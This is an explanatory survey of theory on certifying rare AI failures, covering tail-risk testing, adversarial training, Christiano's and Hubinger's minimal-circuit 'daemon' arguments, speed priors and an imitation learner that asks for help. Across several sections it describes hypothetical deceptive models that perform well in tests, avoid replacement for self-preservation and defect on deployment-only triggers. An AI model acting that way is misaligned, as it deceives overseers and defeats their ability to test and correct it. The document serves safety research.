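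The rule also depends on a reliable judge of failure. If the judge independently misses each failure with probability one half, the bound doubles to 6/n. A judge who always misses one kind of failure is a worse problem, because no number of tests will reveal those failures. False alarms mainly add work, because someone has to check each one. A judge who wrongly flags one output in 10,000 will raise about 300 false alarms in three million tests.

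Language models usually choose their words at random, so the same input can cause a failure on one run and not on the next. The 3/n bound then limits the probability of failure over both the inputs and the model's random choices, not the probability of failure on any particular input. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five small models, trained to refuse harmful requests, on 313 such requests. When Llama-3.1-8B always picked the likeliest next word, it gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the requests. When it answered each request 10,000 times with random choices, 74% of the requests drew at least one answer that the judge, another language model, scored as harmful. Some of these may be the judge's errors, since a judge that wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000 would flag at least one answer for about 63% of the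 requests even if every answer were harmless.

### Retraining during deployment

Developers rarely know the deployment distribution in advance, and it can change. Operators can work around this by collecting the inputs the model receives in use, finding the right answers and retraining the model on them. A guarantee can then hold for every sequence of inputs, with no assumption about their distribution, if it limits the total number of mistakes instead of the probability of each one.

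The halving algorithm is the simplest example. Suppose the learner has a list of N candidate rules, one of which is always right. For each input, it takes a majority vote of the rules still on the list, then learns the right answer and deletes every rule that voted wrongly. When the majority vote is wrong, the learner deletes at least half of the remaining rules, so after k mistakes at most N/2^k remain. The learner never deletes the correct rule, so N/2^k is at least 1 and k is at most log₂ N. With about a million rules (2^20), the learner makes at most 20 mistakes, no matter how long it runs or how the inputs are chosen.

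Computation is a serious obstacle to using this method with neural networks. A network with a million 16-bit weights has 2^16,000,000 possible settings. If each setting is a candidate rule, the bound is 16 million mistakes, and no computer could count the votes of that many rules.

If no candidate is always right, theorists bound the regret, which is the learner's total number of errors minus the total for the rule that does best over the sequence. A learner can keep its expected regret over T inputs and N rules below √(T ln N / 2) by picking rules at random, with weights that shrink when a rule errs. For a million inputs and 2^20 rules, that means at most about 2,600 more expected errors than the best rule. The average regret per input shrinks as T grows, as in Christiano's low-stakes setting.

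These bounds limit the number of mistakes, but not when they happen or how much harm each one does. The halving algorithm might go ten years without a mistake and then make its twentieth. Even a better algorithm can't always avoid mistakes. If the candidate rules are all 2^20 ways of answering yes or no to 20 different inputs, then for any deterministic learner, one of those rules makes all 20 predictions wrong.

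A limit of 20 mistakes, like Christiano's bound, is worthless if one wrong "safe to start" floods the town. Retraining can't undo the flood, though it might prevent another, and the bound no longer applies if an error disables retraining. *Learning Theory*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), makes the same objection, that online training gives only an average-case regret bound, so single errors could still occur. AISI asks whether a similar method could work on candidate actions before they are carried out. Mistakes would then be reversible, but the system would need a judge accurate and efficient enough to check actions in advance.

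### Searching for failures on purpose

If failures are too rare for random tests to find, people can look for them directly, as contractors did in a 2022 adversarial training experiment by Ziegler and colleagues at the nonprofit Redwood Research. The researchers set their classifier to reject any continuation that it gave more than about a 0.2% chance of introducing an injury. It also rejected about a quarter of the harmless continuations, but human raters thought the remaining text was about as good as unfiltered text.

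The experiment compared a baseline classifier with three others, each trained on one more kind of adversarial example than the one before. The first kind was 1,492 passages that contractors wrote by hand to fool the classifier. The second was 12,514 automatic paraphrases of such passages, and the third was 4,904 passages that contractors rewrote using a tool. The tool highlighted the words that most affected the classifier's score and suggested replacements that would lower it. All four classifiers had the same number of training examples, so any difference should come from the kind of example, not the number.

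Random testing could not show which classifier was better. In a random sample of 100,033 passages, each classifier missed two or three of the 2,447 that contained an injury. Two misses correspond to a rate of about 2 × 10^-5 over all passages, with a 95% upper bound of about 6 × 10^-5. We would need on the order of a million labelled passages to reliably detect a halving of that rate.

Contractors took about twice as long to fool the final classifier as the baseline. The average time rose from 13 minutes to 26 with the tool, and from 20 to 44 without it. The final classifier also resisted most of the attacks that had worked on earlier ones. Attacks on the final classifier worked nearly as well on the earlier ones, so its remaining failures had probably been there from the start.

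These times can't be converted into a failure probability, because searchers draw inputs from their own distribution and nobody knows how it relates to D. Treating longer searches as a sign of fewer failures assumes that searchers can find the failures that matter, and that training on the failures they find also removes the ones they miss. The experiment gives some reason to doubt this. Contractors attacking the more robust classifiers tended to produce borderline cases, but the researchers, using different tactics, found more blatant ones. Neither group could have found a failure that depended on a hash value or on the prime factors of a large number.

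Later work has tried to reduce the need to find complete failing inputs. AISI's agenda lists two possible alternatives: relaxed adversarial training, which lets the adversary describe a failing situation without producing it, and latent adversarial training, which perturbs the model's internal activations instead of its input. AISI asks for methods with a high success rate, for example at removing planted backdoors.

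### Reaching a rare event in stages

Ziegler and colleagues also suggested adapting a statistical technique that breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones. The tester draws some inputs, scores how close each one comes to a failure, and keeps the top 10%. The tester then makes small random changes to these, accepting only changes that keep the score above the cutoff. This produces a new sample from the original distribution, restricted to inputs that score above the cutoff. The tester then raises the cutoff and repeats. Six such stages reach an event of probability 10^-6. With 1,000 inputs per stage, this takes several thousand runs of the model rather than millions.

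*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) applies this idea to language models. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) use a version that needs only a model's answers, and test it on ten open-weight models and two commercial ones. They study wasteful behaviour, such as extremely long answers, and report needing as few as 200 evaluations. But they draw their prompts from an artificial distribution built from another model's vocabulary, and they warn against reading the results as failure rates in deployment. They note that OpenAI's simulations of deployment, which use more realistic conversations, lose resolution when a behaviour is rare enough.

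In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) periodically stop the model partway through its answers. They use the model's internal activations to judge which partial answers look most likely to end in the rare event, and draw more of the remaining samples from those.

All of these methods assume that a sequence of more common events leads up to a failure. An answer has to be long before it can be extremely long, so length is a good score for finding excessively long answers. But if a pump classifier fails only when the hash of its input begins with 80 zeros, it may behave normally on an input whose hash begins with 79. The tester then has no such sequence to follow, and the method is no better than random testing.

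### Extrapolating from the worst test results

Suppose a model refuses a dangerous request 9,999 times out of 10,000. One test of that request will almost certainly show no failure, but the tester can learn more by measuring the probability of failure itself. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use the term "elicitation probability" for the chance that a given query makes the model show the behaviour in question. They measure it for a few hundred queries and then forecast the highest value among many thousands.

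The method converts each elicitation probability p into a score ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises with p. For each of the ten highest scores among the test queries, it takes the logarithm of the fraction of queries that score at least that high, then fits a straight line to these logarithms as a function of the score. Extending the line gives the score that only one query in n should exceed, for an n much larger than the number of tests.

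For example, suppose the line passes through p = 10^-6 for the top query in 100 and p = 10^-4 for the top query in 1,000. The values of −ln p are about 13.8 and 9.2, so increasing the number of queries tenfold multiplies −ln p by two thirds. Because the line is straight, each further tenfold increase multiplies −ln p by the same factor. The forecast is p = 0.002 for the top query in 10,000 and 0.017 for the top query in 100,000.

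The line comes from extreme-value theory. Under fairly general conditions, the largest of many independent draws approximately follows one of three types of distribution. For one of them, the Gumbel distribution, the line is straight far enough into the tail. Jones and colleagues support choosing the Gumbel distribution with experiments and an analogy to how a language model's training loss falls with more computation, but they don't prove that it applies.

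In their main experiment, another model wrote up to 100,000 queries on each of 19 topics in dangerous chemistry and biology. The researchers used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, so some of the remaining forecasts must have missed by much more. Fitting a bell curve to all the scores, which relies on ordinary queries to predict extreme ones, did worse, with an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. Its forecasts were too low 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the straight line.

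They also forecast the chance of at least one failure when the model answers each of n queries once. If the model fails on query i with probability pᵢ, this chance is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ), which can be high even if every pᵢ is small. When they used 1,000 queries to forecast failures over as many as 500,000, the average error was 1.3 orders of magnitude.

Most of these results use the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which is quick to compute but misses answers that give the same information in other words. In a smaller experiment, the researchers sampled complete answers, checked them for a keyword, and correctly forecast 75% of the time whether the highest elicitation probability would exceed one half. Sampling like this takes a lot of compute. Angell and colleagues reduce the compute needed by altering the model's internal activations to make harmful answers common, sampling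 from the altered model, and weighting each answer by how much less likely the original model was to give it. Their method can estimate probabilities of around 10^-4 with 500 samples, but it requires access to the model's weights.

Jones and colleagues assume that test queries and deployment queries come from the same distribution, and acknowledge that real adversaries adapt. Angell and colleagues show how much wording can matter. For one request to the model Phi-4, they estimated the probability of a harmful answer at about one in a million, and at 19% after a rewording with nearly the same meaning. They could still forecast the highest risk among held-back rewordings. But they split the rewordings at random, so most requests appeared in both the test set and the held-back set, which makes forecasting easier than it would be for new requests.

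Extrapolation also assumes that the worst queries in deployment follow the same pattern as the worst queries in the test. Suppose that in the earlier example one query in 100,000 contains a phrase that makes the model comply every time. A test with 1,000 queries has only about a 1% chance of including that phrase. If it doesn't, the phrase has no effect on the ten highest scores, and the forecast for the top query in 100,000 is still 0.017 when the true value is 1. The method doesn't bound the probability of such an error, so its forecast doesn't certify the model. Detecting the phrase without trying it would require evidence other than test results, such as the model's weights.

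## Choosing the smallest circuit that does the job

Test results can't rule out a failure that never occurs on the tested inputs. A limit on the model's size might, if the failure requires extra computation that doesn't improve the model's performance. Paul Christiano raised this possibility in *Open question* (2018), where he asked whether the smallest Boolean circuit that solves a problem can be a "daemon", his word for an optimiser that performs well only because this serves some goal of its own. An optimiser here is a program that chooses its outputs by working out their consequences. A daemon might make good predictions as long as only good predictors are kept, and then stop.

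One way to define "solves a problem" is as an average-case guarantee. Let D be a distribution over inputs, and let R(x, y) be a score between −1 and 1 for giving output y on input x. A circuit C solves the problem if

E[R(x, C(x))] ≥ 0, for x drawn from D.

Setting R to 0.001 for a right answer and −0.999 for a wrong one, for example, requires 99.9% accuracy. Many circuits, including dangerous ones, may meet such a bound, and the hope is that the smallest is not dangerous.

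### What a smaller circuit would leave out

Suppose a pump classifier uses 40,000 gates to work out whether the pump is safe, and another 5,000 to work out whether a correct answer would serve its goal. The second calculation gives "yes" on every input from D. Replacing those 5,000 gates with a constant "yes" leaves the classifier's answers on D unchanged, so the original circuit was not the smallest. If the second calculation occasionally gives "no" and the classifier then answers wrongly, the replacement also improves accuracy. Christiano gives a second version of the intuition. A daemon that solves the problem must compute the solution somewhere, so it should contain a smaller circuit that does only this.

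The same reasoning excludes the model that misbehaves when the hash of its input begins with 80 zeros, because computing a good hash takes many thousands of gates and doesn't improve accuracy. Random testing would almost never find this failure, so a preference for small circuits could prevent failures that testing would miss.

But the smallest circuit also leaves out safeguards that rarely affect the output. Checking whether the last 20 bits are all ones, the sign of a cracked casing, takes 19 AND gates. Under the uniform distribution, the check affects fewer than one input in a million, so the smallest circuit with 99.9% accuracy won't include it unless it would otherwise fall just short of that accuracy. At best, choosing the smallest circuit protects against failures that require extra gates, while encouraging those that come from leaving gates out.

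### Upstream and downstream goals

Wei Dai pointed out in a comment that some dangerous goals also save computation. Evolution selected people for reproduction, but working out which actions lead to the most descendants is too hard for a brain. People instead want things like tasty food and friends, which led to reproduction in their ancestors' environment. A minimal circuit might similarly pursue a substitute goal that is easier to compute, and keep pursuing it in environments where it no longer leads to the original one.

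Christiano agreed and distinguished two cases. An upstream daemon pursues something that leads to good performance on the training distribution. A downstream daemon pursues something that good performance leads to, such as its own survival, so it performs well to get it. For example, suppose developers score a pump controller on how well it keeps a tank full. An upstream daemon might aim to keep the motor at full speed, which fills the tank as long as the pipes are intact. A downstream daemon might aim to avoid being replaced, and fill the tank because the operators replace controllers that don't.

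The argument about wasted gates plausibly applies only to downstream daemons. Only they have to work out that filling the tank serves their goal, and a smaller circuit could fill the tank without that step. A circuit that aims for motor speed may need fewer gates than one that reasons about the tank at all.

Christiano thought upstream daemons were much more likely but easier to deal with, because developers can test the controller in a wider range of situations, such as with a leaking pipe. A downstream daemon would behave well in those tests too and look for the first chance to defect unnoticed. So even if choosing the smallest circuit removed only downstream daemons, it would remove the ones that are hardest to find by testing. However, people who worry about daemons often describe one that starts upstream and becomes downstream once it is capable enough to realise that its survival depends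 on its score.

Some problems also can't be solved without an optimiser. If the task is to predict an opponent's moves in a game, a good circuit may have to reproduce the opponent's reasoning. An opponent who knows which games are used for training can play one way in those and another way later, and the smallest accurate predictor will then do the same. Christiano expected to have to assume that the problem is "generic" to exclude such cases, but did not have a precise definition of the term.

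### Why an efficient constructive proof is out of reach

The natural way to prove that minimal circuits are daemon-free is to describe a procedure that turns any daemon into a smaller circuit that solves the same problem. This was easy in the pump example because the 5,000 wasted gates were separate from the rest. In general the parts may be hard to separate, and in an extreme case someone may have obfuscated the daemon. Christiano argues that no efficient procedure could then turn the circuit into a smaller one that still works, which rules out most of the obvious proof strategies.

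The claim could still be true, because it requires only that a smaller circuit exists, and one can sometimes prove that without being able to find the circuit. An obfuscated circuit is usually larger than the program it hides, so it is unlikely to be the smallest. But a proof that covers every daemon has to cover the obfuscated ones, and it can't rely on efficiently reverse-engineering them.

Finding the smallest circuit is also hard. The survey *getting up to speed on the speed prior in 2022* connects this to the minimum circuit size problem, the problem of deciding whether a given table of outputs has a circuit with at most a given number of gates. An efficient algorithm for this problem would mean that one-way functions don't exist, because one-way functions let cryptographers build small circuits whose output tables look random to every efficient program. Almost every truly random table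 needs an enormous circuit, so the algorithm could tell the two kinds of table apart by circuit size. The survey also cites a 2020 result by Rahul Santhanam that, under an additional conjecture, one-way functions exist exactly when a version of the problem is hard on average.

We can therefore expect efficient training to produce small circuits, but not reliably the smallest. The pump argument rules out the daemon only if training gets within 5,000 gates of the minimum. A practical version would need to show that the size gap between daemons and the smallest circuit is larger than the gap training typically leaves, and nobody knows how to measure either gap for a large network.

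### Hubinger's construction

Evan Hubinger argued in *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* (2019) that the answer to Christiano's question is probably yes: minimal circuits can be dangerous. His argument concerns policies, which are rules for choosing an action in each state. A task T consists of states, actions, a distribution p_T over starting states, rules for moving between states, and rewards. Let V_T(π) be the expected total reward of policy π on T. A test C(π, x) is positive if π behaves deceptively from state x, and π counts as deceptive if the test is positive for at least one state.

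The argument has five steps:

1. Take a set of k tasks so varied that the smallest circuit whose average reward over them is at least B doesn't store a policy for each. It searches for a policy that suits the task it is given, and then runs it. A typical task would be to classify an image according to some training data that come with it. Call this circuit π_learn.
2. Suppose that on one of the tasks, T_bad, the policy that π_learn finds and runs is deceptive.
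3. Combine the tasks into a single task T*. Its states are all the states of the original tasks, each labelled with the task it came from, so that no two overlap (a disjoint union). The starting state is random. Each task has probability 1/k, and p_T then gives the state within it. Actions, moves and rewards are as before, and no move leads from one task to another.
4. The reward that any policy can expect on T* is then its average reward on the original tasks:

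V_T*(π) = (1/k) · (sum of V_T(π) over the k tasks).

5. A circuit therefore reaches B on T* exactly when it reaches an average of B on the set. The smallest circuit is the same in both cases, namely π_learn. It is deceptive from some state of T_bad, which is also a state of T*, so T* is a single task whose minimal circuit is deceptive.

The requirement on π_learn is an average over tasks, so by the ε/p bound with p = 1/k, it constrains any one task only weakly. With ten tasks and rewards between 0 and 1, a circuit that is perfect on nine tasks and gets 0.5 on the tenth still averages 0.95. The preference for small circuits adds to the problem, because if doing the tenth task properly takes 300 more gates than guessing, the smallest circuit may guess. Setting B to the maximum rules this out, but the test for deception covers every state, including states the task never reaches, where rewards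 don't constrain behaviour.

### How much the proof shows

One reader commented that the proof uses no property of deception, so C could be any yes-or-no test of a policy's behaviour in a state, such as "calls a cracked pump safe". The proof requires only a circuit that is minimal for an average bound over a set of tasks and that fails the test on at least one of them, so π_learn doesn't have to search for anything.

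The reader also noted that the converse holds. If some single task has a deceptive minimal circuit, then so does some set of tasks, because a set can contain just one task. The single-task and many-task questions are therefore equivalent, and the construction translates one into the other but answers neither. All the evidence for a negative answer has to come from the first two steps, which are assumptions.

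Hubinger accepted that the result is more general, but he would be less confident of its assumptions for other tests. He discusses search to make those assumptions plausible for deception. The quickest search for a policy probably settles on one that is easy to specify. Christiano had already argued that very simple programs are risky, since a short program can solve a hard problem by being a powerful optimiser with a simple goal, and few simple goals match what the developers want. This part of the argument is informal, and Hubinger adds that his example does not apply straightforwardly to real machine learning systems.

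### Would the smallest circuit learn at all?

Another reader questioned the first step. People use machine learning to recognise images because they can't write a program that does it directly. If they could, that program would be faster than one that has to learn first. Selecting for speed is supposed to remove deceptive reasoning, but it should also remove the search and leave only its result. A program with several tasks could identify the current one and run a stored policy for it. At the extreme, it could look up every answer in a giant table.

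Hubinger replied that the smallest circuit is not the same as the fastest program. A computer can read one entry of a table without reading the others, but a circuit has to contain every entry, and all its gates count toward its size. The table also grows with each new task, while a learning algorithm can stay the same size. He expected the smallest circuit to look like a table when there are few tasks and to use learning once there are enough.

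A simple example supports his claim. Suppose each case is a string of 40 bits, and each task has a hidden rule that labels a case by whether some fixed subset of its bits contains an odd number of ones. The input consists of 60 labelled examples and a new case to label. A table with one entry for each possible rule needs 2^40 entries, or about a trillion. A circuit can instead find the subset by eliminating unknowns from a system of equations, which takes roughly a million gates.

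This circuit learns in that it infers a rule from data. But it doesn't try out candidate programs, and the rule it finds only specifies which bits to count, so it can't be deceptive. Hubinger's second step needs a circuit that searches over programs powerful enough to have goals. The objector still suspected that for any reasonably structured set of tasks, a combination of very good heuristics would beat such a search. The main gap in the argument is that nobody has given a set of tasks for which the smallest circuit provably searches this way.

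### Speed priors

Developers could prefer low computation without requiring the minimum. A speed prior is a probability distribution over programs that favours those needing little computation, and a developer might approximate one by adding a penalty for computation to the training objective. The name originally referred to a specific distribution that Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed around 2000. *Musings on the Speed Prior* (Hubinger, 2022) uses it for a family of distributions that penalise a circuit's total gates, its depth (the longest chain of gates), or a program's running time combined with its length.

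The choice matters because running time alone doesn't define a probability distribution over programs. Infinitely many programs stop after ten steps, and they can't all have the same positive probability. One also has to decide how much to penalise length, and the wrong balance between length and running time could favour either lookup tables or simple programs with bad goals. Circuit size avoids the need to set this balance, since there are only finitely many circuits with a given number of gates and inputs. Hubinger notes that this is because the number of gates is itself a kind of description length. He knows of no particular reason why the resulting balance should be the one that prevents deception.

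He also points out that memory weakens the original intuition. If a deceptive program can store the conclusion that it should perform well for now, it doesn't have to repeat the reasoning each time. Removing the deception then saves only the computation needed to look up that conclusion.

Programs that use little computation may also generalise badly. Suppose a program learns to simulate balls bouncing in a box, and in the training data each ball collides only with its near neighbours. Checking only those neighbours saves computation and works perfectly in training, but it fails once the balls mix. More varied training data would correct this particular failure if the developers foresaw the mixing.

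Experiments on "double descent" suggest a similar problem for real networks. As developers make a network larger, its error on new data often falls, then rises to a peak at about the size where the network can just fit its training data, and then falls again. The smallest network that fits the data would be at this peak. Penalising depth instead of size may avoid the problem, since networks of the same total size perform about equally well across a wide range of depths. But a circuit's depth depends only on its longest chain of gates, so a depth penalty does not discourage wasteful reasoning outside that chain.

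### Passing the guarantee on

Even if a preference for less computation kept the outer circuit free of daemons, the policies it finds might still contain them. Suppose the circuit tests 10,000 candidate policies, using 1,000 gates to run each, and then uses 1,000 more to run the winner, for a total of about 10 million gates. A winner half the size would save 500 gates, or 0.005%, while testing one fewer candidate would save 1,000. Pressure to reduce the total therefore falls almost entirely on the search and hardly at all on the policy that chooses the actions. *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* calls this the problem of "forwarding the guarantee". Solving it would require a selection criterion that the chosen circuit also applies when it selects policies.

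In 2021 Christiano called Hubinger's argument a reasonably convincing negative answer, but thought the approach might survive. Suppose developers can penalise computation in a way that makes their own search for models safe without making it less effective. A model M produced this way might still run an unsafe search internally, find a predictor X, and report X's forecast. If the people who evaluate M's forecasts understand why safe search matters, they will trust a forecast more when it comes from a predictor found by safe search. Training on their evaluations would then push M to search safely too. This requires safe search to be competitive and the evaluators to be able to tell how M reached its forecast. Christiano said it was unclear whether the approach would work.

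A project that Hubinger mentored in 2022 looked for a criterion that would also hold for a circuit's parts whenever it held for the whole circuit. One proposal required the circuit to be a tree, with each gate's output feeding only one other gate. Different tasks then can't share any gates, so if the circuit has to be perfect on every task, each task's part must be the smallest tree that solves it. If the circuit didn't have to be perfect, it could again save gates by doing badly on one task. The restriction also makes the circuit much larger, because it has to recompute any intermediate result that it uses twice. Deciding whether the number of ones among 100 bits is odd takes about 400 ordinary gates, but nearly 10,000 if the circuit must be a tree.

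The project also considered making the model's search explicit. The model would either answer directly or write out a learning algorithm for the next stage. The penalty would apply only to the last program in the chain, which produces the answer. The model could defeat this by working out the answer first, without penalty, and then writing a one-line program that prints it.

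## An imitator that asks for help when its hypotheses disagree

Choosing the smallest circuit leaves a developer with one program, which may be dangerous. With unlimited computation, a learner could instead keep every program that fits the data and act only where they agree. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, proved a guarantee for such a learner. It imitates a demonstrator, such as the operator of a pump, and can hand any decision back to the demonstrator. Earlier theory assumed that the environment restarts from time to time. This guarantee applies to an environment that never restarts and to inputs that can change in any way over time.

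### Acting only on agreement

Each hypothesis is a policy that the demonstrator might be following, and it assigns a probability to every action based on everything that has happened so far. The learner begins with a possibly infinite list of hypotheses and a prior weight for each, with the weights summing to 1. Whenever the demonstrator acts, the learner multiplies each hypothesis's weight by the probability the hypothesis assigned to that action, then rescales the weights to sum to 1, which gives the posterior weights. The learner's own actions don't change the weights.

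At each step the learner does three things:

1. It ranks the hypotheses by posterior weight and keeps each one whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and all those above it. Call these the leading hypotheses.
2. It takes each action with the lowest probability that any leading hypothesis gives to that action.
3. These lowest probabilities usually add up to less than 1. With the remaining probability θ, it asks the demonstrator to choose.

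Suppose the learner has three hypotheses about how the pump's operator behaves, and α is 0.05:

| Hypothesis | Prior weight | Chance of starting an intact pump | Chance of starting a cracked pump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 0.2 | 90% | 0% |
| Careless | 0.5 | 90% | 90% |
| Hesitant | 0.3 | 60% | 0% |

The operator is in fact careful. All three hypotheses are leading ones at first. When the pump is intact, the learner starts it with probability 0.6, waits with probability 0.1 and asks for help with probability 0.3. When the pump is cracked, the learner never starts it, waits with probability 0.1 and asks for help with probability 0.9.

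Each time the learner asks about a cracked pump, the operator waits, and the careless hypothesis loses nine tenths of its weight relative to the others. After two such answers its weight is about 1%, so the learner drops it and from then on waits at every cracked pump without asking. Distinguishing the careful hypothesis from the hesitant one takes around 15 questions about intact pumps, because those two hypotheses differ less.

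The learner can also drop the true hypothesis. If its first two questions are about intact pumps and the operator waits both times (a 1% chance), the careful hypothesis falls to 3.6% and is no longer among the leading hypotheses.

### What the theorems bound

All the results assume that the demonstrator's true policy is on the list, with prior weight w. Cohen and colleagues prove that the true policy then stays among the leading hypotheses forever with probability at least 1 − α/w. For the pump, this bound is 75%, and lowering α to 0.002 would raise it to 99%.

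As long as the true policy is a leading hypothesis, the learner is never more likely to take an action unaided than the demonstrator is to take it. Asking for help adds at most θ times the demonstrator's probability of that action, so the total is at most (1 + θ) times the demonstrator's. These factors multiply over a long run, so the guarantee depends on how often the learner asks.

With m possible actions, the bound on questions is

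E[sum of θ³ over all steps] ≤ s, where s = m · α^-3 · (24/w + 12).

This allows infinitely many questions, but θ must approach zero. It also implies that the learner asks at most T^(2/3) · s^(1/3) questions, on average, in its first T decisions. For the pump with α = 0.05, s is about 2.1 million. The bound therefore gives no useful limit until the learner has made 2.1 million decisions, and it guarantees a question rate below 10% only after 2.1 billion.

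The main theorem concerns any event B in the first t steps, such as a flood. Let p be the probability of B if the demonstrator makes every decision, and let Y = t²s/(27p). If the learner makes the decisions instead, then

Pr[B happens and the true policy always stays among the leading hypotheses] ≤ t²s / (ln Y − 3 ln ln(1 + Y^(1/3)))³.

The bound approaches zero as p does, but slowly. Once p is extremely small, squaring it divides the bound by only about eight. The total probability of B can exceed the bound by up to α/w, to allow for the chance of losing the true policy. Lowering α reduces that chance but raises s. For the pump, going from 25% to 1% multiplies s by more than 15,000.

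If the demonstrator would never cause B, the bound is zero. For other events it is very weak. Over 1,000 decisions about the pump, it is below 1 only if p is below roughly 10^-5,570. Multiplying 1,000 factors of at most 2 gives a better bound, which is below 1 if p is below about 10^-301. The theorem's bound becomes better than this product after about six million decisions.

The algorithm does much better in simulation than one would expect from these numbers. Cohen and colleagues tested it on an imaginary travel agent who chooses restaurants for three fussy clients. The learner had 531,441 hypotheses about the agent and an α of 10^-14. Over 32,768 steps, about three eighths of which required a choice, it asked for help an average of 487 times, and no client quit in any of the 20 runs. If the hypotheses start with equal weights, s for this example is about 10^50. The researchers don't know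 whether a better proof could reduce the dependence on α.

### Christiano's hard case

Christiano showed that some dependence on w is unavoidable, in the discussion of Michael Cohen's post about the result, *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*. Suppose there are N equally weighted hypotheses, one of them true, and N decisions that could each end in catastrophe. On one decision, all N − 1 false hypotheses predict the same catastrophic action. On each of the others, a different false hypothesis predicts a wrong action, while all the other hypotheses predict the right one.

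The learner therefore always faces one hypothesis that disagrees with all the others. That hypothesis is usually wrong, but once it is the true one, and the learner can't tell when. To be safe, the learner has to ask every time until only one hypothesis is left, which takes about N questions, or 1/w. The halving algorithm follows the majority, so its only mistake here would be the catastrophic one.

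Christiano estimated that a correct model of a person has prior weight w well below 2^-1000, which makes 1/w far too large to be practical. Cohen replied that the hard case is unrealistic at the start, because most false hypotheses are wrong about almost everything and the first few answers eliminate them in bulk. The slow phase begins only when the remaining false hypotheses all predict well but fail at chosen moments, like Christiano's daemons.

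Vanessa Kosoy, who studies mathematical theories of learning agents, sketched an algorithm that separates the two phases. It assumes yes-or-no decisions and hypotheses that make definite predictions. Let u be an upper limit on the total prior weight of dangerous hypotheses. The learner adds up the prior weight behind each answer, counting only hypotheses that have made no mistakes so far. If one answer leads by more than u, or if no remaining hypothesis supports the other, the learner gives that answer. Otherwise it asks for help. When the lead is more than u, removing every dangerous hypothesis would not change the answer.

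Each early question eliminates about half the remaining weight. Once the remaining weight falls to about u, each question may remove just one hypothesis. But the learner can discard every hypothesis with a weight below w at the outset, so at most about u/w hypotheses remain at that point. The number of questions is therefore of order log(1/u) + u/w. If u is 1% and w is one in a million, that is about 7 + 10,000. In Christiano's case u is nearly 1 and w is 1/N, so the formula again gives about N.

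The dispute is then about u/w, the weight of dangerous hypotheses relative to the true one. Cohen expected this ratio to be manageable, because the part of a daemon that works out the truth should be a simpler hypothesis by itself, much as a daemon should contain a smaller circuit. Christiano replied that the shortest description of a person's behaviour may be a program that generates another program and runs it, and the generated program can take more bits to write down than the whole. If models are a trillion bits long, he would not be surprised if the true one needed 100 bits more than the best dangerous one, which would make the ratio around 2^100.

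Cohen also doubted that dangerous hypotheses would fail one at a time, as the hard case requires. A daemon gains nothing from using up the learner's questions for the benefit of other daemons, and if many daemons choose the same important moment, one question eliminates them all. Christiano answered that a moment many daemons choose is a bad one for each of them, because the learner is sure to ask. If there are a billion capable daemons and the learner can ask at most a billion questions, some daemon should be able to exploit an opportunity at least as good as the billionth best.

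### When asking is itself harmful

The main theorem assumes that an action has the same effect whether the learner or the demonstrator chose it. *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus* objects that asking can itself change events. For example, a self-driving car that stops to ask during an emergency manoeuvre may crash. A dangerous hypothesis can't make the learner act while the true one disagrees, but it can force a question at any moment by disagreeing. The post considers this the decisive problem, since any question affects the outside world somehow. Operators can't solve it by keeping the learner in a safe place until it stops asking, because a new disagreement could still arise later.

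The same post gives reasons to doubt that the true hypothesis would be on the list. Cohen had argued that an imitator can be larger than the person it imitates, so it has room for a complete model of that person. But even if a brain had only 100 neurons with ten relevant settings each, an exact copy would be one of 10^100 hypotheses. If the models are only approximate, a false hypothesis can do better by luck for a while and push the best one off the list. Cohen and colleagues concede that their assumption will often fail, and they leave approximate models to later work.

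### What an efficient learner can keep

The list can be made computable by restricting the hypotheses to programs that run in linear time. A computer could then, in principle, run each one and update its weight. But there are about 10^30 programs of 100 bits, and useful models are much longer.

No shortcut will work for every demonstrator if one-way functions exist. Cryptographers can use them to build a function with a 100-bit secret key whose yes-or-no answers look random to every efficient observer. If a demonstrator follows such a function, a learner with unlimited computation can identify the key after about 100 answers, because each answer rules out about half the remaining keys. An efficient learner gains nothing from the answers, so it has to keep asking for help to stay safe and never becomes useful.

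Ordinary demonstrators may be easier to learn, but Hubinger doubted that real training would resemble the algorithm even then. The guarantee comes from keeping many hypotheses, so that the true one can trigger a request for help when it disagrees with the others. Gradient descent is a local search that ends with one network, roughly the easiest good one to find. Hubinger argued that, for any realistic amount of computation, developers would get more from such a search than from approximating Bayesian updating over a huge list of hypotheses. If the easiest network to find is deceptive, a correct one elsewhere in the search space doesn't help.

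Kosoy replied that the two are not so different. She argued that any effective learning algorithm must perform well after a reasonable number of examples, for a rich enough range of possible truths, and in that sense approximates Bayesian updating. Theorists could then try to prove a bound on how many examples an efficient algorithm needs, and modify the algorithm to ask for help when its confidence is low. She acknowledged that both steps are hard. Hubinger agreed that gradient descent must be roughly Bayesian at some level, but said this doesn't imply that it has the error bounds the guarantee needs.

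One could train many networks from different random starting points and act only when they all agree. If one run in ten produces a safe network, 29 independent runs have a 95% chance of including at least one. If only one run in 10,000 does, the same chance requires about 30,000 runs, and every decision then requires running all the networks. But the runs are probably far from independent. Hubinger cited evidence that networks from the same training process behave alike. Networks that share a flaw will agree on the wrong action.

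Kosoy also suggested using simulated worlds to train a single network to choose between making a prediction and asking for help. It would earn a small reward for an accurate prediction, nothing for asking, and a penalty for assigning any outcome a probability much higher than the true one. After n simulated runs without a failure, its failure rate would be of order 1/n, as in random testing. Hubinger objected that a deceptive network could behave well in the simulations and fail on a signal that appears only in deployment, such as the factors of a large number. Kosoy answered that if the simulations come from a distribution that also covers the real world, the network could not tell the two apart. Hubinger thought this impossible for any system useful enough to compete, since such a system would need access to real data such as text from the internet.

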